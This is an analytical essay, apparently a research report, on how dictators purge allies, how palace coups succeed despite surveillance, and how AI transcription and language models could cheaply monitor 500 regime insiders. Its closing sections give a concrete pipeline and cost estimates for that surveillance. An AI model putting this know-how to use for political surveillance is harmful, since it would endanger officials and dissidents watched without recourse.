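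Rulers like Boumédiène might have concentrated power even without a coup attempt. One test compares 23 leaders who survived an attempt with a weighted mix of other leaders whose scores had previously moved in much the same way. A year after the attempt, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher. But the comparison leaders all came from regimes that suffered successful coups, so they may have been weaker rulers in ways the scores don't capture. The evidence for a lasting effect is also weaker, since the increase over rulers' whole tenures is smaller and of only borderline statistical significance.

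Assassination attempts and outbreaks of civil war serve as placebo tests. Both frighten a ruler and give him an excuse for arrests, yet neither leads to a clear rise in his score. A failed coup probably differs because it forces insiders to take sides in public, which makes preference falsification very difficult for a day or two. The ruler learns who was against him, and his remaining allies learn that an attempt to stop him has failed.

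AI monitoring might help a ruler identify disloyal allies without a coup attempt, which is the first of these benefits. It would not publicly show the other allies that resistance fails, as a failed coup does. The placebo tests can't show which of the two benefits matters more.

### Which allies rulers purge

Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, followed 572 members of sixteen ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020. Rulers purged 91 of them. Founding members, those who belonged to the body when the regime began, were purged at a rate of 32 percent, compared with 11 percent for those who joined later. The difference remains after adjusting for factors such as age, time in office and military background.

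Founders bargained for their posts when the ruler still needed them. They filled their ministries with their own people, and they often knew one another from the original conspiracy. Later arrivals mostly owed their posts to the ruler, who had had time to vet them. Founders were therefore both more dangerous and harder to remove, and in these sixteen bodies the danger seems to have outweighed the difficulty of removing them. However, the sample isn't random, and the Soviet Politburo makes up more than a quarter of it.

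Half of the purged founders went to prison, compared with 18 percent of the purged later arrivals. Goldring and Matthews suggest that prison is often the safest choice for the ruler, since killing a popular colleague frightens the others and letting him go leaves him free to plot. Angola's president Agostinho Neto expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the leadership in the 1970s but did not imprison him. Alves launched a coup that failed, but his men killed seven senior hostages.

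Stronger allies aren't always more likely to be purged. Rulers who came to power in a coup have reason to purge the people who helped them, because those people have already shown that they are willing to overthrow a government. But these rulers lose more by removing allies who command troops, because they need those troops against other enemies.

*Frenemies* (Cuttner 2021) models a ruler who gains more power by purging a stronger ally but is less likely to succeed. A ruler who is weak relative to two similarly powerful allies will attack the weaker one. If one ally is much stronger than the other, the ruler attacks the stronger, because purging the weaker would gain too little. Allies who band together for protection may make a purge more likely, since the ruler gains more by defeating several at once.

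Cuttner also finds that when the outcome is very uncertain, a weak ruler may gamble on a purge, while a strong ruler will protect the advantage he has. A purge alone therefore doesn't prove that the ruler was strong, which complicates Sudduth's account. Baturo and Olar add that researchers can lump purges together with reshuffles and miss less dramatic moves, such as sending a general to a distant embassy, which may get the ruler most of what he wants.

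### Stalin's purges of 1936–38

Stalin had beaten his main rivals for the leadership by 1936, so his bloodiest purges came when his allies were least able to resist. According to figures Khrushchev gave in 1956, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934. Three of the army's five marshals also died in the purges.

Stalin had a great deal of information, but much of it was unreliable. The secret police, the NKVD, ran informers throughout the party and the army and opened people's letters. During the purges it also relied heavily on confessions, often obtained under torture. Interrogators pressed prisoners to name accomplices and got names, so the number of supposed plotters grew with the number of arrests.

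Some opposition to Stalin had been real. In 1932 the party official Martemyan Ryutin circulated a long attack on Stalin that called for his removal, and Trotsky, in exile, had contact with a loose bloc of opponents inside the country. Neither came close to the conspiracies of murder and treason that prosecutors described at the show trials. Historians have found no convincing evidence of the military plot for which Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky was executed in June 1937, and a Soviet court cleared him twenty years later.

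Stalin kept his allies from uniting against him partly by making them take part in the purges. Members of the Central Committee denounced colleagues and voted to expel them, often shortly before their own arrests. Close associates such as Vyacheslav Molotov and Kliment Voroshilov signed lists of people to be shot. Anyone who had signed shared the guilt and could hardly lead a rebellion on the victims' behalf. An official also could not safely ask a colleague what he really thought, because the colleague might describe the conversation under interrogation as evidence of a plot.

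### Saddam Hussein's purge of 1979

Saddam Hussein moved much faster. On 16 July 1979 he took over the presidency of Iraq from al-Bakr, whose deputy he had been. Six days later he called several hundred officials of the ruling Baath Party into a hall in Baghdad and told them about a plot backed by Syria. A senior official who was already under arrest confessed in front of them. Names were then read out, and guards led more than sixty men out one by one while others in the audience shouted their loyalty. Saddam had the meeting filmed. A special court sentenced 22 people to death, and Saddam made party colleagues join the firing squads.

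Nobody in the hall knew who was on the list. A man who stood up to object would probably have been alone, and he might be safe if he sat still. The men in the hall far outnumbered those on the list, but they had no way to confer. By the time they left, each had watched the others cheer, which made it even harder to guess who might privately be horrified.

Saddam knew these people well. He had tightened his hold on the regime after its security chief tried to overthrow the leadership in 1973. According to Koga, Saddam gradually removed rivals by accusing them of plotting, and gave their posts to relatives and men from his home region of Tikrit. Some of the condemned had reportedly opposed his takeover from al-Bakr, which would have been reason enough for him to want them gone. No firm evidence of the Syrian plot has emerged.

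The timing of Saddam's purge fits poorly with Sudduth's statistics, in which rulers who arrive without a coup are least likely to purge at the start. It fits the reasoning behind those statistics better, since Saddam had built up his power for years before he took the title. Cuttner also treats these mass arrests as unusual, because most rulers consolidating power move against only one or a few allies at a time.

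### China's military purge of 2022–2026

Xi Jinping has carried out the largest recent purge of a ruling elite's military members. He chairs the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. China removed both men from the state's military commission on 28 August. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that this left Xi and one other active member on a body that once had seven.

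The party leadership expelled Zhang and Liu on 21 September. Investigators found that they had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party, and taken huge bribes for helping people win promotion, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Military prosecutors were to take over the criminal cases. The army's newspaper said the expulsions had removed a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). In October the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, including Zhang and Liu, Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reported.

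The best public count comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published it in February in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Confirmed or possible purges |
|---|---|
| Generals and lieutenant generals since 2022 | 101 (36 confirmed, 65 possible) |
| Officers who were full generals in 2022 or became so later | 41 of 47 |
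| Full generals whom Xi promoted from 2020 onwards | 29 of 35 |

Lin and colleagues count an officer as a possible purge if he missed important meetings he should have attended. Some of these officers may yet return. One regional commander disappeared and reappeared, although he later lost his post. Adding the October expulsions to the 101 could count some people twice.

Corruption is the official explanation for most of the cases, and some of it was probably real. The Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles and has had serious problems with corrupt procurement, was purged more heavily than any other service. But in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, the political scientist Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang a red herring, because everyone near the top of the army has paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. If he is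 right, Xi could have charged almost any general with corruption, so corruption doesn't explain why he chose these ones.

Christensen thinks Xi saw Zhang either as a direct threat or as someone whose slow progress on military goals suggested disloyalty. He adds that the difference may not matter much. Taylor Fravel estimates that the purge has affected about 52 percent of the army's 176 senior positions, and he takes its depth as a sign that Xi was also unhappy with his commanders' performance. John Culver thinks Xi wants to break up the patronage networks of powerful officers, active and retired, and make the army fully obedient to the party.

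The accusation about cliques fits Culver's reading well, and a ruler who worries about allies acting together could be expected to make it. The accusation doesn't show that Zhang was planning anything. Sudduth points out that rulers also purge as a precaution, before an ally shows signs of disloyalty, because anyone who stays in a powerful post for long can build a following. Chinese leaders are more likely to fall through a party meeting than a military coup, but according to Sudduth, removing a leader at a meeting would still depend on senior officers' willingness to support it.

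Public evidence does not show that AI played a part in any of this. Xinhua did not report how investigators learned about the cliques, and Lin and colleagues explain the purge through corruption, loyalty, performance and factional struggle. China has AI tools for watching officials, so investigators may have used them, but they would not have needed them. Culver notes that after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, feuding leaders replaced six of the seven regional commanders within three years and cut the Central Military Commission from ten members to four, without modern AI.

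### Would better information mean fewer purges?

Better information about which allies are disloyal means fewer purges under a fearful ruler and more under a tolerant one. Suppose a ruler believes that one of his ten generals is plotting but has no idea which, so each has a 10 percent chance of being the traitor. If he refuses to tolerate even a 5 percent risk from any general, he will purge all ten. With a surveillance system that reliably identified the traitor, he would purge only the plotter. A ruler who acts only when the risk from a general exceeds 20 percent would purge nobody without the system and one general with it.

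This assumes that rulers purge people because they believe them to be disloyal. Stalin and Saddam punished many people for plots that probably did not exist, and more accurate information might not have saved them. Goldring finds in *Purges* that dictators also remove allies to consolidate power or to give an angry public someone to blame. A dictator can use an ally as a scapegoat even when he knows the ally is loyal.

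Information about allies' loyalty could reduce purges, but information about their power could increase them. If a ruler purges anyone who might become a rival, a detailed map of who owes favours to whom will give him more people to purge. Vetting also has limits. Xi approved the promotion of all 35 generals who rose to the top rank from 2020 onwards, and within about six years 29 of them had fallen or gone missing. He may have misjudged them, or they may have become dangerous only once they had power. AI monitoring could help with either problem, but in the second case it would lead to more purges after promotion.

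Sudduth's model suggests another way purges could become rarer. Suppose AI monitoring permanently halves the allies' chances of removing the ruler in the earlier example, to 10 percent this year and 25 percent next year. His gain from a purge falls from 0.24 to 0.12, which no longer exceeds the 0.20 he loses by carrying it out. He would purge less because his allies had become too weak to be worth purging, so the decline in purges would be a bad sign for power-sharing.

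Introducing AI surveillance could be more dangerous for a dictator. If his allies have a 40 percent chance of removing him today and expect only a 20 percent chance once the monitoring works, then in the model they attack at once, even if he purges nobody. Real allies might hesitate, or he might buy them off, but he still has good reason to install the system when they are already weak, such as just after a failed coup.

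## How have palace coups succeeded under close surveillance?

Dictators watched their allies closely long before AI by using informers, opening letters, tapping telephones and having officers report on their colleagues. This surveillance probably prevented many coups, but insiders still removed some of the dictators who used it, in several cases with help from the people who ran it.

### What political officers achieved

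A political officer is a loyalist whom the regime places inside a military unit to look for signs of disloyalty. Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, studied a sample of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and found that those with political officers faced fewer coup attempts. Once an attempt was under way, however, the officers did little to defeat it.

Matthews traces both results to how these systems work. Political officers are spread across the army's units, so they hear complaints and notice odd meetings. They report upwards, often through the ruling party, so the regime can arrest plotters before they act. But each is alone among armed soldiers, with no troops to command and no easy way to join political officers elsewhere. Rival armed forces, such as a paramilitary police, are better than political officers at fighting a coup but worse at noticing one beforehand.

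Mozambique's government survived a coup attempt in 1975, the year of independence. It introduced political officers in 1978 and then went more than forty years without another attempt, despite a long civil war.

Matthews infers detection from the lower number of attempts. But some officers may have given up on plotting because they assumed someone was listening, which would help the ruler just as much. A more serious problem is that not every ruler can put political officers into his army, and those who can may differ from those who can't.

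*The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) covers every autocracy that a great power sponsored between 1946 and 2010. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not measurably linked to regime survival. Soviet sponsorship lowered the risk of collapse, which Casey attributes to the coup-prevention methods Moscow imposed on its clients. In a podcast interview, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (Democracy Paradox, 2024), he says that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime.

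The Bolsheviks had devised these methods for their own army when they had to employ officers who had served the tsar. They assigned each commander a political commissar, who at first had to countersign his orders, and a member of the secret police. A commander who wanted to plot therefore had to evade or win over two people who answered to different organisations. Casey thinks the secret police mattered at least as much as the commissars. He considers them a major reason the army did not resist Stalin's purges, in which, by his figure, about 60 percent of the most senior officers were executed.

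Officers dislike this arrangement and have the weapons to prevent it. Ghana's army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 after he tried to bring it under similar control. Muammar Gaddafi tried the same in Libya and nearly lost power in 1975. He tightened his control after each further coup attempt, until the army could not get ammunition without permission from military intelligence. Casey attributes Gaddafi's success to luck. Other rulers built a new, closely watched army during a revolution, or had the Soviet Union impose the system for them.

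So the armies under the closest surveillance were mostly those too weak to refuse it. Some of the safety that Matthews and Casey credit to surveillance may come from that weakness instead. A ruler who tried to impose the same system on strong, independent generals might be overthrown, as Nkrumah was.

### Cameroon's watched officers

Cameroon's army has never taken power, although the country has had much of what usually precedes a coup, including authoritarian rule, violent mass protests in 1990–92 and, more recently, about eight years of civil war in its English-speaking regions. Dongmo (2025) argues in *La surveillance* that effective surveillance of officers, and of politicians who might give them a pretext to act, has prevented a takeover.

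The study relies on documents about a single country. Much of its best detail comes from Jean Fochivé, who ran the political police under Cameroon's first two presidents. Fochivé said that one of his offices only watched military officers. His agents surrounded senior officers with people of "legendary" loyalty, who reported on the officers' movements twice a day. The security services later added Israeli spyware that can break into phones.

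Cameroon's presidents also used two intelligence agencies to check each other. The agencies' duties largely overlap, they coordinate little, and both report to the presidency every day, so each can expose what the other has missed or hidden. Police officers and civil servants have usually run them. Dongmo thinks the presidents avoided appointing soldiers because soldiers might sympathise with the people they were watching.

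Even so, the system missed or failed to stop Cameroon's one coup attempt. On 6 April 1984, members of the Republican Guard, which protected President Paul Biya, rose against him. The intelligence service was 22 years old by then. Biya dismissed Fochivé afterwards but brought him back in the early 1990s, when Biya was again worried about the army.

Dongmo rejects several other explanations by pointing to exceptions. Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, gave most of the command posts in military camps to members of his own ethnic group, and an officer from that group overthrew him in 2021. In Gabon, the general who took power in 2023 had been a favourite of both the president he removed and that president's father. But the surveillance explanation has exceptions too. Dongmo cites a 2022 *Politico* investigation that lists Gabon and Benin, as well as Cameroon, among the suspected customers for mass-surveillance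 software. Gabon had a coup the next year, and Benin had an attempted coup in 2025.

Those governments may never have bought the software or used it on their officers, so this hardly refutes Dongmo. It does show that one country without coups proves little. Dongmo calls surveillance the decisive factor but accepts that it worked together with privileges, rival armed units and ethnic appointments. The documents don't really show how much each contributed. For example, eight of the ten people who have headed the national police since 1983 come from Biya's ethnic and regional group. They may have protected him because they watched the army well or because they had a lot to lose if he fell.

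### Beria and Khrushchev

After Stalin's death in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria controlled a ministry that combined the ordinary police with the secret police. It guarded the Kremlin, supplied his colleagues' bodyguards and could listen to their phone calls. Beria was one member of a collective leadership rather than its ruler, but the others feared he would use the ministry to become another Stalin.

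Khrushchev organised Beria's arrest within a few months. The accounts, mostly from the winners' memoirs, disagree on details but describe a plot that spread through private conversations, usually between two people. By Khrushchev's account, Voroshilov started praising Beria when Khrushchev first approached him, perhaps because he suspected a trap or a microphone. Both men wanted Beria gone, but this preference falsification could easily have ended the conversation for good.

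By 26 June most of the ten members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, knew of the plan. About ten military officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, also took part, but they learned of their task only that day or shortly before. The defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, got some of them past Beria's guards in his official car. The officers waited near the Presidium's meeting room, came in at a signal and arrested Beria. That night they smuggled him out of the Kremlin.

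Beria's agents had little chance to discover the plot against him. Presidium members talked to one another all the time, so the plotters' conversations would not have looked unusual. The officers who arrested him belonged to the army, not his ministry, and had only hours in which they could have leaked the plan.

The plot against Khrushchev in 1964 was much larger. Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, two of his closest colleagues, wanted the party's Central Committee to approve his removal, so they spent months sounding out members on hunting trips, on holidays and during private visits. Dozens of people probably knew about the plot by October.

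One of them was Vladimir Semichastny, the chairman of the KGB, as the secret police was called by then. His agency provided Khrushchev's bodyguards and ran the leadership's telephone lines. After Beria's fall, party leaders had also largely stopped the secret police from spying on people of their own rank, which protected Khrushchev's colleagues from both him and the KGB.

The plot involved so many people that word of it leaked. In September a bodyguard named Vasily Galyukov, who had worked for one of the plotters, contacted Khrushchev's son Sergei. They drove to the woods outside Moscow so that nobody could overhear them. Sergei warned his father, who by Sergei's account found it hard to believe that these particular men would unite against him. Khrushchev asked Podgorny about the plot, and Podgorny denied everything. Khrushchev asked another colleague to look into it and went on holiday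 to the Black Sea. The leadership summoned him back on 12 October, and two days later he agreed to retire.

Khrushchev lost power despite an accurate warning, which reached him through his son rather than the KGB. Even if he had believed it, he would have needed people to investigate and make arrests, and the KGB, which normally did both, was working for the plotters.

Casey's results are also limited as evidence about a ruler's safety, because Casey studied whether regimes survived, and the Soviet regime easily survived Khrushchev's removal in 1964. A system that stops generals from overthrowing the party can still leave the party's leader vulnerable to removal by his colleagues.

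### The killing of Park Chung-hee

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had three agencies that watched the elite and one another: the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), the army's Security Command and his own bodyguard service. On 26 October 1979 the KCIA's director, Kim Jae-gyu, shot Park at a private dinner. Kim also shot the head of the bodyguard service, Cha Ji-chul, with whom he had been quarrelling for months.

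Kim Jae-gyu, the South Korean intelligence chief who shot President Park Chung Hee at a dinner in 1979, seems to have told only two subordinates, about half an hour beforehand. He left the table, told them to deal with the president's guards when they heard shots, and went back in. The dinner was in a building run by his agency, so the staff who might have noticed something odd worked for him. Historians still argue about how long he had been planning the killing, but if he decided that day, there was no earlier plan for a rival agency to find.

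Kim removed the ruler but did not take power. He had invited the army's chief of staff, Jeong Seung-hwa, to the same compound that evening without telling him why. After the shooting they drove together to army headquarters, where Kim tried to get martial law declared while hiding his part in the death. Another dinner guest told officials who had fired the shots, and the army arrested Kim within hours. Power passed instead to Chun Doo-hwan, the head of the Security Command, whose job, like Kim's, had been to watch for coups. Chun had been investigating the murder, and in December he arrested Jeong and took control of the army.

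### How a small plot wins support

Kim's failure at army headquarters fits political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of how coups work. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He studied seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 especially closely, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

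Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer, like the allies in Boix and Svolik's model, acts on what he expects the others to do. The stronger or more popular side therefore does not necessarily win. Most officers learn of a coup only after it has started. They may have no strong view about who should rule, but they do not want to fight fellow soldiers or end up on the losing side.

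Plotters win by making their victory look inevitable. They might seize the main radio station and announce that the armed forces have taken over, even if only a few hundred soldiers have joined them. If other commanders believe the announcement and hear nothing to contradict it, they stay in barracks or declare their support, and the announcement becomes true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Senior officers find it easier, since a general who gives orders can appear to act for the whole army. Albrecht and Koehler also find that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by the lower and middle ranks.

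Allies may hold back from a rebellion in the hope that others will take the risk. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the opposite happens during a coup, because the winners purge the losers. An undecided officer therefore has reason to join the likely winner early.

Singh's account matters for surveillance because it implies that plotters don't need to recruit most of their supporters in secret. Suppose each person they tell beforehand has a 5 percent chance of giving the plot away, either by informing or by saying something that an informer overhears. Better surveillance might raise this to 20 percent. With these invented numbers, the chance that a plot stays secret is as follows.

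| People told beforehand | 5% risk from each | 20% risk from each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 40 | 13% | 0.01% |

On these numbers, better surveillance makes a plot as broad as the one against Khrushchev practically impossible, but a plot with two accomplices would still stay secret more often than not. The table assigns every confidant the same independent risk of exposing the plot, whereas real plotters choose people they trust, and a plotter who runs the secret police can suppress a report. Close surveillance probably shifts coups towards small groups with direct access to the ruler. These groups start with less support, so their success depends more on what everyone else does in the first few hours.

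Niger's coup of 26 July 2023 went roughly this way. Mohamed Bazoum was an elected president, not a dictator, but he depended on his guard as dictators do. General Tchiani had commanded the guard since 2011. In March 2021, two days before Bazoum took office, it beat back an attack on the palace. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) calls the guard one of the country's most professional and best-resourced units.

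In Niger in 2023, General Tchiani's presidential guard shut President Bazoum inside his residence, reportedly when Bazoum was about to replace Tchiani as its commander. It is still unclear how many officers knew beforehand or how they communicated. Because the guard was already at the palace, a warning would have helped Bazoum only if another unit could have got there before the guard acted.

At first the rest of the army did not seem to support Tchiani. The presidency announced that loyal troops were ready to attack unless the guard backed down. That night a group of officers from different services declared on television that they had ended Bazoum's government. The next day the army command endorsed them, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed within the forces. We can't know whether the commanders had agreed in advance or decided overnight. If they decided overnight, the guard won the army's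 support in about a day without the risk of recruiting its commanders first.

### Attempts that failed

The coup attempt in Benin on 7 December 2025 began in a similar way. According to Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, members of the special forces seized the national television station, tried to detain President Patrice Talon and took senior officers hostage. Their leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, was known to criticise the government's handling of the war against jihadists in the north. Anyone watching him could have learned that he was unhappy, but other officers were too, and knowing this would not have revealed when a coup would happen or who would take part.

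The plotters in Benin got on television but did not catch President Talon. Loyal troops resisted, Nigeria carried out airstrikes to support them, and the West African bloc ECOWAS intervened quickly. The attempt collapsed within hours. Officers trying to judge which side would win probably gave more weight to the free president and the foreign aircraft than to the broadcast. In Niger, the plotters had held the president from the start, and no foreign force came.

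Plotters who control the surveillance can still fail. The KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 with the defence and interior ministers. They confined the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home but left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free to rally opposition in Moscow. Commanders hesitated, even the KGB's special forces did not storm the parliament building where Yeltsin was, and the attempt was over in three days. Its leaders had much more support beforehand than Tchiani is known to have had, but they never persuaded the rest of the security forces that they would win.

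A ruler can also survive a coup that nobody detected if enough armed men stay loyal. South Vietnam's president, Ngô Đình Diệm, had built up several overlapping intelligence agencies and a paramilitary force because he feared his American-trained army. Paratroopers still surprised him in November 1960 and nearly overthrew him. Casey told Democracy Paradox that the paramilitary Civil Guard held them off until loyal troops arrived. This fits Matthews's division of labour between forces that detect plots and forces that resist them. Diệm purged the army's command further, which made more officers resent him, and in 1963 the army removed him with American support.

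Even a few hours' warning can help defeat a coup. By the afternoon of 15 July 2016, a Turkish officer had told the intelligence service that something was planned for that night. The plotters feared discovery and began hours early, while people were still awake and able to fill the streets. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said he first heard of the coup that evening, from his brother-in-law rather than the intelligence service. He then spoke to the country live on television through a journalist's phone, which made it hard for the plotters to claim they had already won.

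### Plots that never enter the record

Historians know about all these cases because the plotters acted. If the secret police arrest three colonels before they act, the public may hear of a corruption case or a retirement, or nothing at all. We can therefore learn from famous successes that insiders sometimes beat close surveillance, but not how often they do.

Most coup datasets do little to correct this. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, left out plots and rumours, partly because newspapers often ignore them. They rejected about 800 events that earlier researchers had recorded as coups, 167 of them because nobody had openly challenged the ruler. Most of those 167 were plots and rumours, such as an alleged conspiracy in Haiti in 2000 for which the government arrested eight senior police officers.

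Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, checked the coup record for Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against memoirs, archives and regional scholarship. International sources reliably covered successful coups, covered failed ones less well and were most likely to miss plots. Jordan and Saudi Arabia often get credit for avoiding coups altogether, a reputation that may partly reflect how little news of their elite politics reaches foreign newspapers. Only three of the ten datasets reviewed in the paper included plots, and those three relied heavily on the same few Western sources.

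Leaving out plots that were stopped before they became open attempts makes surveillance look weaker than it is. Suppose 100 groups of insiders begin to plot in each of two countries, and half of the attempts that reach the open succeed. If the secret police in the first country stop 60 groups, 40 make an attempt and 20 succeed. If the police in the second stop 96, four make an attempt and two succeed. A dataset of open attempts alone would give a success rate of one half in both countries, although insiders in the first remove ten times as many rulers.

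About half of coup attempts succeed. Roughly half of Singh's 471 attempts failed, and an updated version of Powell and Thyne's list has 245 successes and 246 failures. Capozza argues that the success rate mostly reflects plotters' caution, because they act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. That would explain why the rate has barely changed even as attempts have become much rarer. If that is right, we could learn very little from the success rate of palace coups about whether a new form of surveillance was working. The number of attempts would be a better guide, though allies also attempt fewer coups when they are content.

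## What can AI now read of officials' messages and conduct?

Secret police forces used to record more than they could listen to. A person needs about an hour to listen to an hour of tapped conversation, so a ruler had to choose which insiders to monitor. Department 26 of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, handled telephone taps and hidden microphones. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi files, by the early 1980s the department lacked the people and equipment to carry out all its surveillance orders inside the country.

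Language models can now do most of this listening and reading, so a ruler with access to his insiders' words can closely watch five hundred officials instead of only ten generals.

### From a phone to an alert

A state can most easily collect the material it already holds. A ministry runs its own email server and issues its officials' phones, so its security staff can copy messages without breaking into anything. Banks, airlines and land registries keep records that a dictatorship can usually demand. Cameras that recognise faces or number plates show where people went, as do phone companies' records of which masts a phone connected to.

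Private phones are harder to monitor because many messaging apps encrypt messages all the way from one phone to the other, so a wiretap yields only scrambled data. American investigators encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Governments get around this with spyware, which takes over the phone and copies messages after the phone has decrypted them. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can also switch on the microphone. Most officials now carry a phone everywhere, so such spyware can let a government listen to them without planting a bug. The Stasi often had to break into a building to plant one, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

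Software then turns speech into text, and its accuracy depends on the language and the recording. OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe has an error rate of about 9 percent on real-world recordings in nine languages and about 19 percent on another test covering 22, according to IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026). Errors at these rates usually leave the gist of a conversation clear, but they can garble a name or a date, which may be what an investigator most needs. Language models can also translate, so a president doesn't have to rely on interpreters from the same ethnic group as the officers he is watching.

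Next, a language model reads the text with written instructions, which might be to note complaints about the president or requests to meet in private. It can write a line about each message and a daily brief about each insider. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, takes in up to a million tokens at once, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Models by DeepSeek* (2026). That is about 750,000 English words, which could cover more than two weeks of one busy official's messages. The model could detect, for instance, that the official gave two colleagues different reasons for the same trip.

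AI can map who meets whom without reading any messages. Five hundred insiders form 124,750 possible pairs, far too many for analysts to follow, but a program can easily record how often each pair calls, meets or travels together and pick out changes. In 1964 Brezhnev and Podgorny sounded out colleagues on hunting trips, which would have left few messages to read. Had they carried mobile phones, location data would have shown who kept joining them, and several phones going offline on the same afternoon would have stood out. But this data would not have shown what they discussed, and Soviet leaders often hunted together anyway.

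Finally, the software scores what it has found and sends anything above a threshold to a person. If a general called a colleague at midnight, that person has to work out whether the general was plotting or worrying about a sick parent. A government can start generating such alerts long before it knows how often they are right.

### What it would cost to read 500 insiders

Suppose a ruler wants to read and hear everything that 500 insiders write and say for a year. Microsoft reports that the average worker in its data receives 117 emails a day and 153 messages on Teams, its chat program, each weekday. If each insider has 270 messages every day of the year, and the average message has 150 words, or 200 tokens, the total is about 49 million messages and 9.9 billion tokens.

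GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model for routine work, costs $0.10 per million tokens it reads and $0.50 per million it writes (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At those prices, reading all the messages would cost about $990, and writing a 50-token note on each would add about $1,230.

Speech costs more. Suppose each insider spends three hours a day in calls and meetings that the state can record, for a total of about 33 million minutes a year across all insiders. Microsoft sells transcription for $1.67 per 1,000 minutes, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 hits near-top accuracy at $1.67 per 1,000 minutes* (2026). Luna could then read the transcripts and write summaries a tenth as long. A stronger model, GPT-6.2 Sol, could reread the most suspicious tenth of everything for $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to ModelIndex.ai's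 *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| Task | Amount in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the messages and write a note on each | 49 million messages | $2,200 |
| Transcribe calls and meetings | 33 million minutes | $55,000 |
| Read and summarise the transcripts | 4.9 billion words | $1,000 |
| Reread the most suspicious tenth with a stronger model | 1.6 billion tokens | $4,900 |
| Total | | about $63,000 |

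This is about $126 per insider. The workload is a guess, but the cost would matter to a government only if the estimate were many times too low. If the insiders wrote and talked five times as much, the cost would be about $315,000. Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for all the reading and note-taking would cost about $320,000 plus transcription, at the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Models that reason at length before answering would cost more, because their reasoning is billed as output.

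A dictator would be unlikely to send his generals' messages to an American company, but he could run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on his own machines. The load averages only about 500 tokens a second, which one large server could probably handle. Such a server might cost several hundred thousand dollars, a small sum for a state.

Paying people to do the same work would cost about 275 times as much as the AI. Listening to the calls and meetings once would take about 300 full-time staff, each working 1,800 hours a year, and reading the messages at 250 words a minute would take about 270 more. At an assumed $30,000 a year each, their wages would total about $17 million. The ruler would also have to trust nearly 600 people with the private conversations of his whole elite.

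He would still need people to check the alerts. If the system sent 20 alerts a day and each took half a working day to check, ten investigators could keep up. At the same wage, they would cost $300,000, nearly five times as much as the computing.

The average American wiretap in 2025 ran for 47 days and cost $92,963, including installation and monitoring. Wiretapping 500 people for a year at that rate would cost about $360 million. American wages and court rules make this figure a poor guide to what a dictatorship would pay, but it shows how much labour close listening has required.

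Hacking officials' phones may now cost more than having AI process what they write and say. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged $650,000 to hack ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 setup fee. Even without the fee, that is $65,000 a phone, hundreds of times what it would cost to have AI transcribe and read everything the phone's owner said and wrote in a year.

### Systems that look for corruption

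The best-documented systems for watching officials are Chinese, and most look for corruption. The most ambitious was Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. According to the South China Morning Post's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, it could draw on more than 150 protected government databases to map officials' social relationships.

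The system looked for events such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official's relative or friend. It estimated how likely each event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a threshold. It could also check one source against another. If an official claimed to have spent public money on a village road, the system could check satellite images for the road. Discipline officials had spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns in old data to train the system.

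Zero Trust worked from records of money, property and family ties. The article doesn't mention private messages or phone calls. One researcher admitted that the system was not very good at explaining how it reached its conclusions. An official who used it in Hunan province said his staff treated its results only as a reference and checked them.

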